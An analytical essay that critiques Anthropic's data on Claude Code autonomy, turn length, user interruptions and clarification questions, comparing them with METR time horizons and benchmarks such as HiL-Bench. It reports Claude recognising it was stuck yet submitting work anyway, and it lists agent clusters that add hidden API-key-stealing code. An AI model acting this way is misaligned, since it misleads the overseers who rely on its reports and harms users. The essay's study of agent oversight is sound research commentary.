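Claude's longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code nearly doubled during the autumn of 2025, while the typical stretch stayed under a minute. Anthropic took this as evidence that people were giving Claude more independence and that its models could have handled even more. People probably did give Claude more independence in their most ambitious projects, but these data are weak evidence of how much more it could have handled.

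### What counts toward a turn

Turn duration is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because it also depends on things that have little to do with how much Claude decides for itself. If a project's tests take 20 minutes to run, a turn with one edit and one test run lasts more than 20 minutes. A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as fast as usual, so a turn spent entirely on writing would shrink from 45 minutes to 18. Claude Code can also start subagents, helper agents that work on parts of a job at the same time, so three 15-minute parts that would take 45 minutes in sequence can finish in 15.

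Permission prompts may also distort the measure. If the clock kept running while a prompt waited for approval, a developer who went to lunch without answering one would have produced a long turn in which Claude did almost nothing. The researchers don't say in the main text whether they subtracted these waits. If they didn't, some of the longest turns came from slow approvals rather than from Claude working independently.

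### One turn in a thousand

Only the very longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, averaged over seven days, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every other percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

A 45-minute turn lasts as long as sixty median turns, but few people see one often. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Code, a typical session has about four turns, so someone with average habits would see one 45-minute turn in a thousand turns, or roughly 250 sessions. A small group of heavy users probably accounts for most of these long turns.

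The percentile is a threshold, so a turn that ran all night counts the same as one that ran 46 minutes. The chart also leaves out automated runs. People who want Claude to work alone for hours have good reason to automate the run, so the chart may be missing much of the most independent work.

The figure slipped after mid-January, and Anthropic gives it as about 42 minutes when comparing it with outside tests. The researchers suggest two possible causes. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which made sessions more varied. People also returned from the holidays and may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. If hobby projects did lengthen turns over the holidays, they also contributed to the early January peak that Anthropic used to calculate the near-doubling. The rise to 42 minutes is still an increase of about 70%.

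### The argument from a smooth curve

Turn length rose smoothly. Anthropic argues that if it depended only on what a model can do, it would have jumped at each new model's launch. The company infers that other causes, such as growing trust and more ambitious tasks, also contributed. If people were lengthening their turns without a new model, the model they already had must have been capable of more than they had been asking of it, which is Anthropic's argument for a deployment overhang.

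A smooth curve is weaker evidence than this suggests, because people take time to discover what a new model can do. A developer might give it small jobs for two weeks before trusting it with a large one, and her colleagues might not switch to it for a month. A sudden improvement in the model would then produce a gradual rise in turn length. The seven-day average smooths the curve a little more, since it turns a one-day jump into a week-long slope.

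The curve may also have jumped when a new model was released. Latent Space described it as dipping while the number of users doubled and "then rebounding with the release of Opus 4.6". Anthropic's text mentions only the decline. One rebound during rapid growth proves little, but Anthropic argues that there were no such jumps.

Even a perfectly smooth curve would show only that better models weren't the sole cause of the longer turns. An overhang also requires that those turns went well, since a developer who lets Claude run for 45 minutes instead of 25 has given it more independence whether or not she can use the result. Anthropic doesn't report how often its customers' longest turns succeeded.

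### How a change of users can move the figure

The 99.9th percentile can rise or fall while nobody changes how they work. Suppose that 0.2% of experienced users' turns last more than 45 minutes, and 0.02% of newcomers' turns do. If experienced users supply a share *w* of all turns, the percentage of turns over 45 minutes is

0.2*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*).

The 99.9th percentile passes 45 minutes when more than 0.1% of turns last longer than that, which happens when *w*, the experienced users' share of turns, is more than 0.08/0.18, or about 44%. If experienced users supply half of the turns, 0.11% of turns last longer than 45 minutes, so the percentile is above 45 minutes. If many new users join and the experienced users' share falls to 30%, only 0.074% of turns are that long and the percentile drops below 45 minutes, even though both groups work exactly as before.

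The numbers are invented, but this could explain the slight drop after mid-January, when the number of users doubled. It's less clear whether changes in the mix of users raised or lowered the figure in the autumn. Claude Code was growing then too, and newcomers should have lowered the figure, so the rise among established users may have been steeper than the chart shows. But people who had joined in September were experienced by December. If they used Claude Code much more heavily than newcomers did, experienced users could have supplied a growing share of turns despite the new arrivals, which would have raised the percentile.

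The same uncertainty applies to the steady median. Anthropic attributes the steadiness to the stream of new users, who are less likely to give Claude full latitude. If so, the median turn among established users could have lengthened without changing the overall median. The researchers could separate these effects by comparing people who had the same amount of experience in October and in January. They used session counts to show that people approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience, but they don't break down turn length this way in the main text.

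There is better evidence that tasks became more ambitious. For the June report, Anthropic estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average session's value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. A shift toward more expensive kinds of work doesn't fully explain the rise, because value also rose within each main kind, by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. The prices are rough, and a valuable task isn't always a long one, but the increase fits Anthropic's account.

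The effect of more ambitious tasks is hard to separate from that of better models, though. A developer may give Claude a bigger job because she trusts it more, or because a new version has just finished a task the old one couldn't. The product also changed, but faster models and subagents can't explain the rise because both shorten turns. They may have hidden part of it.

### Results among Anthropic's own staff

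To assess outcomes, Anthropic studied its employees' use of Claude Code. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each task had succeeded. Between August and December 2025, the success rate doubled, but only for tasks at the most complex level. Over the same period, the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Unlike the length of turns, these figures address whether the work turned out well when people stepped in less. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 during those months, so the staff were using better models by the end. One would expect fewer interventions and more successes even if people adjusted as fast as the models improved, with no unused ability at any point. To find an overhang, the company would need to hold the model fixed and see whether people who left it alone more got results as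 good as those who didn't.

The intervention count has its own weaknesses. Interventions per session would fall if employees split their work into shorter sessions, even if they stepped in just as often per hour. Anthropic's staff also know the tool unusually well and can ask the people who built it for help.

We also can't tell the starting point from a doubling, since a rate can double from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. A later figure gives some idea of it. According to the AI news site gentic.news, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest open-ended tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. That puts the rate at about 26% in November 2025. The two sets of tasks may not match exactly, but if Claude was failing at around three-quarters of the hardest work that autumn, employees had good reason to watch it closely.

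### METR's five hours and Claude Code's 42 minutes

Anthropic also compared its data with METR's well-known test of what models can do. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers. Anthropic's two figures, 45 seconds and 42 minutes, are both much shorter.

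The five hours are a person's working time, however. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and usually takes an average of the times of those who succeed. Each task then has a length in human hours. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

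*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the calculation doesn't use the time the model takes.

METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps and write code more quickly. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a job of 4 hours 50 minutes in about 41 minutes. The longest turns in Claude Code may therefore have involved about as much work as the tasks METR found Opus 4.5 could complete half the time. At the same speed, the median turn would correspond to around five minutes of human work, far below the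 horizon. But a short turn doesn't mean that the user was holding Claude back, because the user may have needed only a small change, such as an edit to one line.

A 50% success rate is also a poor basis for leaving an agent alone. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unless a user can tell in advance which tasks it will reliably complete, she has to check them all. The tests also differ from most work in having clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when reviewers assess their work as a whole.

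Anthropic acknowledges most of this, warning that the two measures aren't directly comparable because METR tests models in idealized conditions, without human interaction or real consequences. In a footnote, the researchers add that they don't attempt to reason across the two measures. Yet they also conclude that the measures together suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle, a conclusion the comparison does little to support.

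### What later work on time horizons adds

METR's trend gives a rough check on how much model improvements could have contributed to longer turns. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, with some signs of faster growth recently. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over the roughly fourteen weeks from late September to early January, the slower rate implies growth of about 40% and the faster rate about 75%. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose by at least 80% over that period. Turn length needn't grow at the same rate as ability, but the models improved fast enough to explain a large part of the increase.

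The trend is more reliable than the time horizon estimated for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about two to eleven hours.

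Equal increases in the time a task takes people also don't mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

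Newer Claude models have far longer horizons. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra advises against taking that estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which was as high as its tasks could reliably measure. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June, says METR found that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR warns against this misreading, because the 16 hours are how long the work would take a person.

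In November, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with an updated evaluation that had much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that models continued to improve quickly but were weaker where the work called for judgment. In one task METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

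Data from inside AI companies raise a more direct problem for the idea of an overhang. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These extrapolations start from a different index of ability, so METR's measurements aren't necessarily off by as much. But if models manage much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, they couldn't have made good use of some of the independence that people appear to be withholding.

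### How much Claude does per request

Counting Claude's actions avoids the problems of timing them. In the June report, Anthropic found that Claude took about 10 actions per user prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. The figure covers October 2025 to April 2026 as a single period, so it can't show whether Claude did more per prompt over time.

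How much Claude does per prompt varies with the user's expertise. In a typical session, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Claude rated expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely people framed their instructions, what they asked it to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating applies to the task at hand, so in Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert.

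Experts also tend to bring different jobs than novices do. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the family of Claude model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. The four steps from novice to expert compound to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment, so most of the raw difference seems to come from other things that vary with expertise.

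More actions don't always mean more independence. If the shop's developer lists six changes and the order in which to make them, Claude may take many actions while making few decisions. The researchers therefore also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to Claude or to the user. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the "how" decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the "what" decisions. Claude tended to take more actions when users delegated more, but it did a fair amount of work per request even for people who made most of the detailed choices themselves.

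### The research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger change in its own laboratories. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three statistics intended to help the public follow AI companies' progress, including one on how much AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been below 1% in February.

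Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while people supervise, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This is AL4 on the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely without people. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5 by August, though over 90% was at the level of collaboration with AI or higher.

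For this figure, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude examined how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. As in the February study, Claude was labeling its own work, and outside raters might have judged it differently. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators the access to check such measurements.

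The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months also depends on where the cutoff for AI leadership is set. Suppose a researcher wrote a third of the code for a typical experiment in February and a tenth by August. The task might move from collaboration to AI leadership, and it would then count in full toward the increase. If many tasks were just below the cutoff in February, a moderate increase in what Claude did could move many of them above it. Anthropic's research is also a more favorable setting than most, because its staff have early access to new models and much of their work is programming.

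METR studied a related question at Anthropic from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speedup. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, which fits the absence of any work at AL5. Outsiders can't examine most of the reasons for that judgment because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

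## Who stops the work more often, Claude or the user?

Anthropic's February study found that on complex tasks, Claude stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. Stanford researchers who examined a smaller, public collection of Claude Code sessions found that users interrupted slightly more often than Claude asked. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as a question. Neither result shows that Claude asks at the right moments, and in experiments that tested this directly, coding agents often failed to ask for information they needed.

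### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic measured experience by the number of sessions a person had run. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

People who trust Claude enough to stop approving its actions interrupt it more often, which Anthropic attributes to a different way of supervising. If Claude proposes to edit the wrong file in the online shop's code, a newcomer can say no at the permission prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Her experienced colleague, who has turned the prompts off, sees the edit happen and presses Escape to interrupt Claude.

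The Decoder pointed out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. But a session usually has about four turns. If interruptions were spread evenly, experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, would interrupt about 31% of sessions at least once, compared with 19% for newcomers.

The increases in auto-approval and in interruptions may not involve the same sessions. More than half of the most experienced users' sessions may still have included some manual approval, and the extra interruptions could have come from those sessions. If Anthropic's account is right, people should interrupt more often when auto-approval is on than when it is off. Anthropic has the records to check this, but the study's main text shows the two trends only separately.

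Data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, don't show whether people watch long turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used Claude Code records from the company's customers. In 83% of the very longest turns, the user was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. The measure makes such a contrast almost inevitable, because one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute one. A developer who silently watches the screen counts as inactive. Jellyfish also can't tell an interruption from a message that gives Claude more context.

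### Did people change, or did the group change?

Auto-approval could rise with experience even if no individual became more trusting. Suppose that out of 100 new users, 20 auto-approve every session and the other 80 never do, so the rate is 20%. If 8 of those 20 and 12 of the other 80 are still using Claude Code after 750 sessions, the rate among the remaining users is 40%.

The people who reached 750 sessions were unusual. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who got that far before the study came out in February had averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. They may have disliked permission prompts from the start. People who struggle with the tool may also stop using it early. In its June report, Anthropic found that novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, against 5–7% for everyone else, though people who abandon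 a session may keep using the product.

More experienced users also tended to have a better model, because a user's tenth session could fall at any time in the autumn or winter, but her 750th could only come near the end. Some of the rise in auto-approval may therefore be a response to Claude's improvement. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare them with newcomers who used the same model in the same week.

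The default settings pushed in the same direction. Permission prompts were on by default, so some newcomers who approved each action may have trusted Claude as much in their first week as in their twentieth. Anthropic acknowledges this. Its documentation now gives auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor. This change offers a way to test how much the old default mattered. If newcomers began to interrupt more once they stopped getting prompts, that would support the idea that interruptions replace approvals.

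Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic suggests in a footnote. When Anthropic interviewed its own staff, many described starting Claude on simple tasks and gradually handing over more complex ones. But task difficulty probably can't explain the whole increase. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI agents, reports that users interrupted 7.1% of turns on the most complex goals in Anthropic's data. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, which is more than difficulty alone would explain even if they attempted only the hardest tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two rates come from different samples and Claude's complexity ratings are rough.

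Longer turns are another possible cause, because they give the user more time to step in. Suppose newcomers' turns contained about five actions and experienced users' about 12, like those of novices and experts in the June report. Over 100 turns, newcomers would interrupt 5 times in 500 actions, or once per 100 actions, and experienced users 9 times in 1,200, or 0.75 times per 100. Experienced users would then interrupt more turns but let Claude do more between interruptions. The real difference in turn length may be smaller, because expertise at a task isn't the same as time spent with Claude Code.

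### Questions and interruptions on harder tasks

Anthropic compared how often users interrupted Claude with how often Claude stopped itself, using 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions grouped by the complexity of the user's goal. Both kinds of stop became more common as goals became more complex, but Claude's increased faster. The main text doesn't give the rates, but according to Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while users interrupted 7.1%. Anthropic puts the sampling uncertainty below 0.9% for every category, so the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

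Anthropic's study contains two "more than twice as often" comparisons that are easy to confuse. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped the work 2.3 times as often as users did (16.4% versus 7.1%). The Decoder reported the first comparison and Cosmic the second.

The gap between Claude and its users seems to be much smaller on simple tasks. The rate at which Claude stopped to ask more than doubled from the simplest tasks to the most complex, reaching 16.4%, so it started below 8.2%. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a later policy post, describes the increase as a rough doubling and adds that users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. On the simplest tasks, Claude may therefore have asked in around 8% of turns, while users interrupted in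 perhaps 6% or 7%.

The comparison with users also depends on what the users are doing. If half of them stepped away whenever Claude started a long job, interruptions would fall, and Claude would ask "more often than users interrupt" without asking any more questions. How often Claude asks on hard tasks compared with easy ones is therefore better evidence about Claude.

### A public dataset with the opposite order

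*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to record their work with coding agents and publish it on GitHub. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and for those the researchers measured the same two rates that Anthropic did. Claude asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

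The researchers were surprised that Claude's rate, 3%, was so much lower than in Anthropic's study. Harder tasks there can't fully explain the gap, because Anthropic's figures imply a rate of about 8% even for the simplest tasks. The turns were also shorter, with a median of about 20 seconds compared with 45 in Anthropic's study, so Claude had less time to run into a problem.

The definition of a question probably matters more. As an example of a stop for clarification, Baumann and colleagues give a use of Claude Code's question tool, which shows the user a set of options. Claude can also end a turn with a question in ordinary text, such as "Should the discount come off before tax?" Anthropic had Claude read the session and identify why it had stopped, which could pick up both kinds of question. If Baumann and colleagues counted only uses of the tool, they would have missed many questions.

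Plans are another borderline case. In Plan Mode, a Claude Code setting for larger jobs, Claude first writes a plan for the user to review, edit or approve. The tool that presents the finished plan accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls in the Stanford data but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. In these turns, Claude had already paused to show its plan, and the user redirected it before it changed any code. The researchers counted these as interruptions by the user, but they could equally be counted as stops by Claude. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns overall, so these cases account for roughly 0.7 percentage points. Counting them as stops by Claude instead would put both rates at about 3.8%.

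The Stanford collection covers 589 people, all early users of a new recording tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the tool. Sessions in which the user threw away everything Claude had done may never have reached GitHub, so some of the least successful work is probably missing. Anthropic's sample is far larger and includes private projects, which makes it the better guide to Claude Code users in general. But outsiders can inspect the Stanford sessions and recount them under another definition.

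Users mostly corrected Claude after it had stopped, so counting interruptions misses most of their corrections. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, for example by reporting that a fix didn't work or asking for a different approach, which is ten times the rate of interruptions. The exact figure is uncertain because a small language model labeled the messages, and it agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

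### Reasons for stopping

Anthropic also had Claude work out the reasons for stops from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The researchers then merged some similar reasons by hand and listed the most common ones.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
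| To obtain test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They already had the help they needed | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To have an action approved first | 11% | They had changed their minds about the requirements | 5% |

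Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, so 48% in total concerned what the user wanted. A further 33% were to ask for test results, diagnostic information or access. Some of these requests require little judgment, since an agent without a password will find that it can't log in even if it is bad at recognizing its own uncertainty.

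Users also interrupted Claude for reasons other than catching errors, so experienced users' interruption rate doesn't show how often they caught one. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied context or corrections. In another 17%, some users may have been responding to Claude doing too much, but others were tired of waiting. In another 14%, the user had enough help or wanted to take over. If the mix of reasons was the same at every level of experience, users who interrupted 9% of turns would have stopped Claude to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns.

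These are Claude's interpretations of why people acted. The reason is clear when a user pressed Escape and then typed a correction, but if she closed the window instead, Claude may have guessed that she had received enough help when she had in fact given up.

### Does Claude know when it is unsure?

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". A well-calibrated agent would ask for more information when it was likely to go wrong without it, and otherwise carry on. The researchers warn that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the result.

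An agent that asked completely at random could produce the same rise. Suppose it has a 1.5% chance of asking a question at each action, whatever the task. The chance that it asks at least once in a turn of *n* actions is

1 − 0.985^*n*.

If an agent had a 1.5% chance of stopping to ask a question at each action, whether or not it was unsure, it would ask in 7.3% of five-action turns and 16.6% of 12-action turns. The second rate is more than double the first and very close to the 16.4% in Anthropic's data. The 1.5% is invented for illustration, but complex tasks probably do involve longer turns. Counting questions per action would show whether Claude asks more readily on hard tasks or just has more chances to ask, but not whether the questions were needed.

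Plan Mode could also produce the rise. People have more reason to ask for a plan before a large change than before a one-line edit, so scheduled pauses will be more common on complex tasks. Choices between approaches made up 35% of Claude's stops, and some of these may have occurred because the user had told Claude to consult them before starting.

Training also affects how often Claude asks. Anthropic says it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions, but also wants to avoid an agent that stops too often. This training could make Claude better at recognizing when it lacks information, or just more likely to ask whenever a task looks complicated. Either would raise the number of questions on hard tasks.

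The effect of a question also depends on the product. Anthropic's documentation lists the question tool among the few things that Claude Code doesn't approve automatically in any mode, so people who have turned off permission prompts can still get questions. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, a post on a programmer's blog, describes a release of 1 July 2026 that let the agent carry on if nobody answered its question within 60 seconds, and a later fix. Until the fix, Claude could stop to ask a question and then proceed without an answer because the developer was away.

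### Experiments with missing information

Researchers can test an agent's judgment by removing information it needs and seeing whether it asks for it. Unlike Anthropic, they know in advance which questions are necessary.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave models incomplete versions of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems from GitHub. The models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. When the instructions were incomplete, interacting with a simulated user improved the models' performance by up to 74% over working without interaction.

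A harder test comes from the data company Scale AI. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted 1,131 gaps in 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, usually three to five per task. Some gaps were missing facts. For example, one database question asked about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick" in seconds. Others were ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The researchers chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing, and rejected tasks that models could often complete without help.

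Agents could send questions to a simulated human. A language model compared each question with the list of planted gaps and returned the missing information if it matched one. Otherwise it replied only that the question was irrelevant. The researchers calculated two scores:

- Recall is the share of planted gaps that the agent resolved by asking. An agent that makes silent assumptions has low recall.
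- Precision is the share of the agent's questions that matched a gap. An agent that asks about everything has low precision.

The table shows the results for software tasks. An agent had three attempts at each task, and a success on any of them counted.

| Model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
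| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

Claude completed the most tasks when it had to ask, but nearly three-quarters of its questions did not address the planted gaps, and it left about two-thirds of the gaps unresolved. It did much better on database tasks, with a recall of 61.2%, a precision of 54.3% and a completion rate of 39.3%. The researchers suggest that on software tasks, models fall back on common programming practice, which gives them a plausible answer even when it is wrong for the job.

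The fall from 69.1% to 9.4% makes Claude's judgment look worse than it was, because an agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a task only 41% of the time. Precision may also understate the quality of its questions, since any question that wasn't about a planted gap counted as irrelevant, even if a real colleague would gladly answer it. The agents worked in a research program instead of Claude Code, which has its own instructions and question tool. Most requests to Claude Code presumably have fewer gaps than these tasks, so the results don't show how often Claude goes wrong in ordinary use.

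Trinh and colleagues show that noticing a problem and asking about it are separate skills. In the records of failed attempts, Claude often recognized that it was stuck. In 45% of what they classed as alignment failures, it said so in its reasoning and submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often went ahead on a mistaken belief without noticing that anything was missing. If Claude behaves similarly in Claude Code, the number of questions it asks understates how often it is unsure.

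Many of the gaps also became apparent only during the work. When the researchers gave Claude the description of a database task but no way to explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. In the shop's case, Claude discovered the tax conflict only after a test failed, and asking for clarification before opening any files would probably not have uncovered it. Plan Mode lets Claude read files before it proposes a plan, which should reveal some problems early, but others will appear only once it starts making changes.

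Some tests encourage agents to ask questions. *ClarEval* (2026) rewrites clear programming problems as vague ones and instructs the agent to ask questions if anything is ambiguous. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent has to question a simulated client about important details before it builds the software. These tests are useful for comparing the quality of questions, but an agent that asks good questions when instructed to may not ask any when a user only tells it to fix a bug.

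Later work supports the distinction between how often an agent asks and how well it chooses when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) compared several methods on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. An agent that asked every time would catch every vague instruction but also ask needlessly about every complete one. The agent trained with the paper's method asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on about 84% of all instructions. Other methods asked at similar rates to one another but differed substantially in accuracy.

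Training can improve this judgment. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding questions that matched a gap, penalizing irrelevant or repeated ones, and adding a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Precision and recall both rose on tasks it hadn't seen. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the models learned more than what to ask about one kind of task.

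Another approach is to check whether the answer to a question would change the program. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, asks many unnecessary ones. CONTRA has the agent write programs based on different possible answers, run them, and use differences in their behavior to decide which questions to ask. If the shop takes a fixed $10 off a $100 order and tax is 10%, the total is $99 with the discount applied before tax and $100 with it applied after, so Claude needs to ask. If the discount is 10%, the total is $99 either way, and Claude can carry on. In tests with agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, CONTRA best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones.

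## How risky are the actions, and how many have a person involved?

By Claude's own estimate, most of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public API carried little risk, and about three-quarters had a person involved in some way. These estimates are a reasonable guide to routine use but are less reliable for the rare actions that could do serious harm, partly because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether those actions were real or part of a test.

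### Two scores from 1 to 10

Claude scored each tool call in the API sample for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following a person's explicit instructions, and a high score means it seemed to be operating independently.

Anthropic describes the risk score as a measure of how bad a mistake would be, not how likely one is. An agent that almost always fetches the right patient's file could get the same score as one that often fetches the wrong file.

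The researchers didn't define what separates a 4 from a 5. They left this to Claude's general judgment, so it could consider things they hadn't anticipated. As a result, the scores are better for comparing actions than for measuring any one of them. Claude judged an action it scored 4 to be riskier than one it scored 2, but not necessarily twice as risky. A 4 also doesn't correspond to any particular sum of money or chance of injury.

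Anthropic says the vast majority of actions are low-risk, which goes somewhat beyond what the scores show, because a low score doesn't necessarily mean low risk in absolute terms. The scores show that Claude considered most actions much less risky than a few others, but they don't show whether the low-scoring actions are safe enough to leave to an agent.

### Medical records, cryptocurrency and routine checks

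The researchers averaged each score within a cluster of similar calls. The table shows some of the clusters Anthropic chose as examples of high risk or high autonomy. An API key (first row) is a kind of password that lets a program use an online service.

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
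| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes onto live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Stealing passwords and gaining extra access as part of red-teaming | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a system is running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

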